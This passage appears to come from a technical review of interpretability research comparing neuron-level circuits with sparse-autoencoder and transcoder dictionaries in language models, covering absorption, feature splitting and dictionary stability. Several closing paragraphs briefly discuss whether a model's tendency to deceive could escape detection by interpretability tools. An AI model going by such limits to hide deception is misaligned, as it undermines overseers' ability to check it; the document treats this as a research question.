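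The results for connections are less encouraging: starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, or around 100 per neuron, for a faithfulness above 80%, whereas the string-closing circuit in the weight-sparse transformer had nine in total. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons.

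### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Subject-verb agreement could be an easy case, so Arora and colleagues also tried two-step questions. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first work out that the state is Texas and then that its capital is Austin. Anthropic researchers had used a learned dictionary to find these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of that work, the model's prediction of Austin drew on separate units for "Texas" and "say a capital".

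Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the Dallas question, they excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active on everything, and RelP then found 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers picked 23 of these whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

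The groups match those from Claude, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who already knows the steps and has 257 descriptions to choose from will probably find a few that fit. The other 234 neurons, 91% of the total, are not in the diagram.

The interventions are more convincing. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen for that group. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and in the expected way. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one.

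One neuron in layer 23, described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals, had a large effect on its own. By scaling its activation, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions, so that a question about Dallas would get the answer "Texas". A single neuron can therefore control a recognisable step of reasoning, at least on questions of this form. The experiment does not show how scaling the neuron affects unrelated text.

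### Neurons as a dictionary for the MLP output

The dispute is less clear-cut than "neurons or dictionary" suggests. If wⱼ is column j of the down-projection and xⱼ is the value of neuron j, then in Llama, where the down-projection has no bias,

MLP output = W_down x = Σ xⱼ wⱼ

This has the same form as the dictionary formula, with each neuron contributing a direction wⱼ scaled by a coefficient xⱼ. An MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and an output of 4,096 numbers, so its neurons already form an overcomplete dictionary for that output, with 3.5 directions per dimension.

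Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which gives 28,672 units. The SAE for the same output has 32,768. The main experiment therefore compared a dictionary the model learned in training with one of similar size that researchers fitted afterwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe an MLP block that keeps only its strongest neurons as a narrow transcoder.

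The formula also helps explain the factor of 100. A neuron's direction wⱼ generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates. If one neuron distinguishes singular from plural, a circuit of neurons needs one node to represent that distinction, while a circuit of output coordinates may need hundreds or thousands.

The two dictionaries still differ. The neurons' sum is exact, while an SAE leaves an error. But most neurons have at least a small nonzero value on every token, while an SAE's training makes most latents exactly zero.

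The neurons also contain information that the output lacks. Suppose three neurons write to a two-dimensional stream along the directions used earlier for French, code and DNA. The output (0.6, 0.8) could come from DNA alone or from French and code together, and the neuron values show which. An SAE trained on the output would attribute it to DNA in both cases, because that is the sparser explanation. But the later layers don't receive the neuron values either. Neurons are therefore the better units for explaining how the block produced its output, but it isn't obvious that they are better for explaining what the rest of the model does with it.

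In MLP activation space, the same neurons are only the axes, one per dimension. If a neuron activates on both Korean text and HTTP requests, treating its output direction as a dictionary entry doesn't separate the two. The finding counts against the view that circuits need a *learned* dictionary, but it isn't evidence against superposition.

### What the neuron circuits leave open

Neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily monosemantic. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit that processes sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". One neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. Another has positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A third neuron's description mentions the word "Times".

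The same thing happened with addition. On 10,000 problems with numbers up to 99, each of the ten possible last digits of the sum had at least one neuron whose attribution scores indicated it well. The neuron for sums ending in 7 has a description about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about American presidents. Perhaps the neuron represents numbers that end in 7. But the best neuron for sums ending in 1 has a description about the word "and" before lists, which is harder to reconcile with arithmetic.

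Shabalin and Piotrowski's results fit these cases. They tested how well examples of one unit's activations could be told apart from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole activation range.

The choice of metric also keeps the circuits small. The difference between the logits of "are" and "is" doesn't change when a neuron raises both equally, so the circuit can omit neurons that only make a verb more likely. Mean ablation may make the circuits smaller too. If the averages come from the test sentences, an ablated neuron still carries whatever those sentences have in common, such as being in English. The tests with zero ablation avoid this problem, but not the one with the metric. Both effects apply equally to the SAE circuits, so they don't bias the comparison, but 200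 neurons are not enough to produce a sentence.

The "200 neurons" may include fewer than 200 different neurons, because a neuron is counted once for each position where it appears. In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", one layer-19 neuron appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so it counts three times. Counting this way makes sense if the question is what happens at each position.

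The comparison included no SAEs for MLP activations, although Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on them. A dictionary for the 14,336-dimensional activation space might give still smaller circuits, or cleaner ones of the same size. Arora and colleagues showed only that neurons can match the SAEs people currently use for circuits.

Finally, neurons cover only part of the model. In the "secretaries" circuit, middle-layer neurons at the subject respond to whether it is singular or plural, and late-layer neurons at "cars" affect the verb. Attention has to carry the information from the subject to "cars". Attention outputs and the residual stream have no neurons, so the alternative to a learned dictionary there is to use the raw coordinates, which are not a privileged basis.

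### The case for learned dictionaries

Marks and colleagues wanted circuits that people could use as well as read, and they consider neurons and attention heads too polysemantic for this. They improved a classifier by finding the latents it relied on, having a person judge which were irrelevant to the task, and removing those. The person can only judge units with a recognisable meaning, and if an irrelevant property shared a neuron with a relevant one, removing the neuron would damage both. The agreement and capital experiments don't test this kind of editing.

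Anthropic's researchers went further and replaced the MLP blocks altogether. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders. In these, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k, summed over layers k up to ℓ

Here a_k holds the latent activations at layer k, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the MLP output at layer ℓ. A latent can write to many layers, so one node can replace a chain of similar nodes in successive layers, which makes the circuit much simpler. The dictionaries had up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer test model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

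For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold attention weights and normalisation factors fixed and add back the transcoder's errors, so the output matches the original model's exactly. They then draw a graph of how the active latents affect one another and the output. One prompt gives the 18-layer model an invented name, "National Digital Analytics Group", and asks it to finish the acronym after the N. In the graph, separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents for saying each word's first letter, and meet at latents for saying "DAG".

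Even with their weaker parts pruned, such graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so a learned dictionary doesn't solve the problem of size. An exact match with the output also doesn't prove that the latents work the way the model does, so Ameisen and colleagues altered latents in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph. They generally did, with some deviations. Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other organisations have since replicated and extended this work on Neuronpedia.

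Without the added errors, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

One of the Claude experiments found units for the idea of an antonym, which individual neurons may not represent. Claude 3.5 Haiku used these units when given "the opposite of small is", and when the researchers replaced them with units for synonyms, the model answered "little". Arora and colleagues looked for the same structure in Llama's neurons with 54 prompts in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons for particular languages and tens for concepts such as "hot" or for scales such as temperature, but no single neuron that represented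 "antonym" across the prompts. The comparison isn't decisive, because Llama may represent the relation differently from Claude.

Dictionaries also help explain attention. The graphs above show what information attention moves but not why, and RelP has the same gap because it freezes the attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the weights through pairs of latents. An attention score, before the softmax, is a weighted product of two residual-stream vectors. If each vector is a sum of latent directions, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of latents. A neuron's output direction could enter such a sum too, but much of the residual stream comes from attention blocks and token embeddings, which have no neurons.

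### Replacing whole MLP blocks with a few neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared their dictionaries with neurons by setting all neuron activations below a threshold to zero. This reproduced the MLP outputs and the model's predictions less well than transcoders did. Arora and colleagues object that the most direct test would be to run the same gradient-based tracing on neurons instead of latents. Ameisen and colleagues say that the remaining steps of their method would work with MLP neurons and still give useful insights.

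Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the threshold comparison on Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest activations in a layer. With neurons, the error in the MLP output was larger than if they had always used the average output, and the model's predictions changed a lot. They then trained one linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this map, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the reconstructed MLP output was still much less accurate.

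So some of what a transcoder reconstructs hardly affects what the model predicts. However, the corrected neurons aren't quite the same as the raw ones, because the linear map changes the direction each neuron writes in, and that map was trained partly to improve the predictions.

Another of their tests uses the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output of a block responds to a small change in each input. If a transcoder computes its output the way the MLP does, the two Jacobians should be similar. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The latents that match a neuron reached about 0.3 on their own, while those that match no neuron reached only about 0.05.

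This favors neurons, but the test covers only very small changes to the input, so it could miss a latent that matters when a feature switches fully on or off.

Cross-layer transcoders may have a similar weakness. In two public ones, the more a latent writes to later layers, the less it tends to resemble a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original model's computation. If they are right, some of the simplicity of the Claude graphs comes from the transcoder rather than the model.

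In an experiment on arithmetic, neurons and transcoder latents gave matching results. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski then found latents matching these neurons in three public transcoders. Removing the latents' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other latents that write to the same part of the output had a strong effect.

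Neurons don't do better in every comparison of this kind. Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how much of a graph's influence on the output runs through its units rather than through errors. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons, but TopK transcoders didn't.

### Benchmarks, probes and steering

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues (2025) provides a wider check, but its circuit tests use whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, so they compare attribution methods and don't directly test neurons or latents. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on these tests with Llama 3.1. On average over five tasks, its circuits missed perfect faithfulness by 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. A simpler gradient method also scored 0.08, so RelP's clear advantage on individual neurons did not appear with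 these larger components.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as an intermediate result. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents did no better on this test than the raw dimensions of the hidden vector. A supervised method, which learns directions from examples of the variable, did best.

Probing gives a similar result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents did no better than ordinary logistic regression across 113 classification tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same tasks to compare neurons with latents from eight transcoders, and the neurons did at least as well in every model. Recognising particular two-word phrases was again the exception.

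*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for steering, which means changing activations to push a model's output towards some concept. Several of the simpler methods did better than SAEs, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

These probing and steering results weaken the case for SAEs but give little support for using neurons, since most of the winning methods don't use individual neurons either. Those methods also require the researcher to know which concept to look for and, in most cases, to have labelled examples of it. A dictionary needs no labels, so it may be most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to test. Automatic neuron descriptions could also help find such concepts, but polysemanticity is a bigger problem for this purpose, because without a task the researcher can't tell which of a neuron's meanings is relevant.

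## Is there one correct dictionary?

If a model has one true set of features, dictionaries trained in different ways should recover it. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that such a set exists and that dictionary learning would find it, given a large enough dictionary. The conjecture could be wrong because the model has no such set, or because it has one that autoencoders don't recover.

### Matching latents in two models

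Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on the same data with different random seeds, then trained a dictionary on each. For each latent in the first dictionary, they found the latent in the second whose activations correlated best with its own over about 41 million tokens. The correlation was 0.91 for the Arabic script latent, 0.92 for DNA, 0.92 for Hebrew and 0.85 for base64.

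The researchers had picked these four latents for close study. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This comparison slightly favours the latents, because each latent had 4,096 candidates for its best match and each neuron had 512.

Latents that respond to the same text can seem to have different effects. Bricken and colleagues compared how much each latent raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. For the two Arabic latents, these effects correlated at only 0.23. In the most extreme pair, both latents respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their effects on tokens correlate negatively. Both strongly promote the full stop that follows "pone", and they differ only in their effects on tokens that may be too unlikely there to matter. When the researchers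 looked only at the effects on tokens that actually came next, latents with similar activations generally had similar effects.

Superposition can also make two networks look more different than they are. Suppose each neuron in one network combines two features, pairing 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, while the neurons in another pair 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. If the features are independent and equally strong, each neuron's best match in the other network has a correlation of only 0.5, even though both networks represent the same features.

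Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested this on toy models with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two models of each size from different seeds, paired up their neurons and averaged the correlations, then did the same with autoencoder latents. With 16 or 32 neurons, the average correlation was much higher for latents than for neurons. In the 32-neuron models, which both stored nearly all the features, it approached 1. With 8 neurons it fell, probably because the two models had stored different features. Using latents also increased agreement between image classifiers trained from different seeds, but the study didn't test language models.

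The toy models had a shared set of features by construction, so the experiment shows what to expect if such a set exists. The result for image classifiers is consistent with a shared set, but it could also occur if two dictionaries agreed on the most frequent patterns and differed on everything else.

### Autoencoders with different seeds

A stricter test is to train several autoencoders on the same activations, changing only their random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* counts a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other autoencoder. By this measure, two autoencoders for Pythia-160M with about 33,000 latents each shared 42% of them, and two for Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 each shared 30%.

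One unshared latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 in detection. The latent paired with it in the other autoencoder responds to fragments inside longer words. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each did not appear in any of the other eight.

Larger dictionaries agreed less with each other, which counts against the conjecture that they would converge on the true features. But longer training increased agreement, and the larger dictionaries had no more training data than the smaller ones, so some of the disagreement may come from undertraining.

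Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than 30% or 42%, partly because they compared only decoder directions, though the model and dictionary size also differed. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of autoencoder:

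| Autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share for TopK, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Stable latents contribute far more to reconstruction and prediction than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found this even when they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to allow for unstable latents activating less often. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings much more often (39%, against 11% for stable ones). In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, so stability reflects something about the trained model that description scores don't always capture.

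The individual directions of the unstable latents change from run to run, but together they span similar subspaces, so these latents aren't just noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrestricted directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the autoencoders could describe the same plane with different sets of directions.

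In GPT-2, however, the directions of the unstable latents have an effective dimension about 60% of the whole space's. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a vector's squared length on average. Gerasimov and colleagues found closer agreement than that between seeds, but saying that seeds find the same subspace is a much weaker claim here than in the artificial example. They don't claim that all unstable latents have this cause.

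### Larger dictionaries, finer latents

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, and this changes what the latents mean. A single latent in a small dictionary can correspond to several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

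The finer latents often make distinctions that help predict the next word. With 512 latents, one responds to "the" in mathematical prose and promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem". With 16,384, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". The split between letters and digits in base64 also helps predict the next token. The tokenizer would merge two consecutive digits into one token, so a digit token is never followed by another, and the digit latent promotes digits much less than the letter latent does.

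Bricken and colleagues suggested that splitting happens because the true features come in tight clusters, and a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. If so, the exact size of the dictionary would matter less, since a small one would give a rough version of the same list of features. But splitting has no obvious stopping point. With enough latents, an autoencoder could give every activation vector in its training data its own latent, which would be perfectly sparse and accurate without explaining anything.

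Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only refine smaller ones. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones).

The first experiment, called stitching, added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacks, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller dictionary already has that information, the reconstruction gets worse because the same component is added twice. In that case, the new latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead.

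In a dictionary of 1,536 latents for GPT-2, 657 didn't closely resemble any latent in a dictionary of 768. One of these, which responds to "make sure", captures information that the smaller dictionary missed. On tokens where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

This alone doesn't refute the conjecture, which allows small dictionaries to be incomplete. The more serious problem is that some latents in the larger dictionary each resembled several in the smaller one, as if combining them. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which favours a single latent for "blue square" over separate ones for "blue" and "square", just as it favoured a separate latent for code with French comments.

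Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It described 49,152 latents with 2,304 units, using about four units per latent. It broke the direction for "Einstein" down into units for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's components, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

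The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, though, so "Einstein" isn't just the sum of its components. Some components are also odd, such as the one for Californian cities in the latent for the Android operating system. The experiment shows that latents share recognisable parts, which makes it hard to call them atomic, but it doesn't show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

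### Absorption

Agreement between seeds wouldn't prove a dictionary correct, because training can produce the same error every time. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one such error, which occurs when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can include the S direction in its latent for "short" and leave the general "starts with S" latent inactive on that word.

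They first showed this in a toy model with four perpendicular features and an autoencoder with exactly four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all of them. The researchers then made one feature, the child, active only when another, the parent, was active. The parent was active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always at strength 1.

As with French-commented code, a single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct an input that has both features, at a lower L1 penalty. If the child's latent does this, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.27, with no loss of accuracy. The autoencoder learned this solution, in which the encoder switches off the parent's latent on these inputs by subtracting the child's strength from the parent's.

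The model in this experiment has one true set of features, all linear and sparse, and the dictionary is the right size. The autoencoder still learns a different set because that set has a lower loss.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. One latent in a public autoencoder seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the S direction was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

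Removing the "short" latent's contribution greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the researchers first took the S direction out of that latent, removing its contribution had little effect, so the model was using the S information inside the latent.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't eliminate it. Spelling is an extreme case, since a word's first letter never changes, but "greyhound" implies "dog" almost as reliably, so the problem probably isn't limited to spelling.

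Splitting is usually easier to deal with than absorption. In another autoencoder, one latent responded to tokens starting with a capital L and another to tokens starting with a lowercase l, so one can use both to detect the letter. With absorption, the missing cases are scattered among latents for particular words, and one can't tell from the main latent which cases it misses. Chanin and colleagues worry that absorption could also affect latents meant to detect bias or deception.

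### The unexplained error

Even a dictionary with millions of latents doesn't capture the whole activation vector. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, and each explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 12 million. The researchers describe their set of features as incomplete.

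Perhaps the error consists only of features that the dictionary hasn't found yet. If a dictionary lacked a feature for French, its error on French text would be roughly the French direction times the feature's strength. A weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates could estimate that strength, so a linear map should predict much of the error.

Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear map from the activation can predict about half of the autoencoder's error vector and over 90% of its length. This is consistent with features missing from the dictionary, but an autoencoder that reconstructed every activation 10% too small would also leave a perfectly predictable error. The contexts that larger autoencoders reconstructed poorly were mostly the same as those for smaller ones.

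The other half of the error might be something else. A more thorough search for the right active latents barely reduced it, so the simple encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. If part of the error isn't a sum of missing directions, adding directions may be an inefficient way to remove it.

### Days of the week

Some features take more than one direction to represent. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024, first titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*) reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. It uses 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. In many layers, the representations of the starting day or month form a circle when plotted along their two main directions of variation.

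A circle suits this task because moving forward two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day. But GPT-2 also has circular representations and does very badly on both tasks, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model uses it to calculate.

A dictionary could describe the circle in several ways. Seven latents, one for each day, would represent every day exactly with one active latent. Each would be easy to interpret, but the list wouldn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. That information would be in the angles between the latents' directions, whose cosine is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. Another dictionary could use four latents, for the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes, but most days would then need two active latents. Those axes could point anywhere in the plane,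 so training with different seeds might well produce different axes.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studies this problem for curves and surfaces in general. An autoencoder that reconstructs the activations accurately must preserve their shape, even if no single latent describes it. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the paper argues that concepts with several dimensions have several valid dictionaries, so we should expect dictionaries trained from different seeds to differ.

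It is now disputed whether the weekdays form a continuous ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) uses 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" to study how Llama 3.1 8B represents uncertainty between two days. Suppose each day is a point at distance 1 from the centre. If the model averages the points for Monday and Thursday, the result is 0.22 from the centre, whereas a point on the ring would stay at distance 1. For Monday and Tuesday, the average is 0.90 from the centre, which is much harder to distinguish from a point on the ring. It therefore helps that the prompts include days two and three apart as well as adjacent days.

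As its title indicates, the paper favours spokes, which are separate directions from a common centre. A dictionary with one latent per day would describe spokes fairly well. Seven points on a circle can look like a ring even if the model never uses the positions between them, so a circular plot alone is weak evidence for a curved feature.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Researchers have now fairly well established that models represent many recognisable properties as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the further claim that everything a model computes consists of such directions, each with a meaning people can understand. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the whole model. Some researchers hoped to use such a list to check safety properties, for instance that a model will never lie.

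One objection to the idea of a single correct dictionary is that the world may not come divided into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one feature or a group of features for different breeds, and "greyhound" could be its own feature or a combination of "dog" with others. Feature splitting raises the same question in practice, since a larger dictionary can always split features more finely.

Even if all of a model's computation uses directions, some of those directions may not correspond to anything meaningful in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. If a language model had a similar internal variable, the texts that activate it might look unrelated. A good dictionary would then contain latents that score badly for interpretability, and someone selecting for high scores would discard them.

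A system can also behave as if it knows something it doesn't represent anywhere. A pocket calculator gives the same answer for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, but no part of it represents the rule that order doesn't matter. A chess program may choose a move by searching thousands of positions, without representing the reason for its choice. If a language model's tendency to deceive arose like this, from many small dispositions, there might be no deception feature to find.

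These arguments show only that the strong hypothesis could be false. Nobody has shown that an important behaviour of a language model has no corresponding directions, and this would be hard to show, since a search for them might fail only because the dictionary is poor.

### Useful without being unique

A dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* similarly treats a dictionary as a practical way of dividing up activation space. Three latents may be better than one for studying base64, but one may be enough to detect it in a large collection of text.

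What researchers have shown about particular latents holds even when an autoencoder trained from a different seed divides the same activity differently. For example, when Bricken and colleagues held a latent at a high value, the model produced text that matched the latent's description.

Gerasimov and colleagues reduced the dependence on the seed by pooling latents from several autoencoders, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. However, this method wouldn't remove errors that all the original autoencoders share, such as absorption.

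A dictionary that is useful for finding features can still be inadequate for showing that a feature is absent. If a latent responds to deceptive text and changing the latent alters the model's behaviour, that is evidence that the model represents something related to deception. If no such latent turns up, the feature could still be in a dictionary trained with a different random seed or in the reconstruction error.

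Researchers also have to show that a dictionary is useful, and standard scores may not be enough to show this. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.
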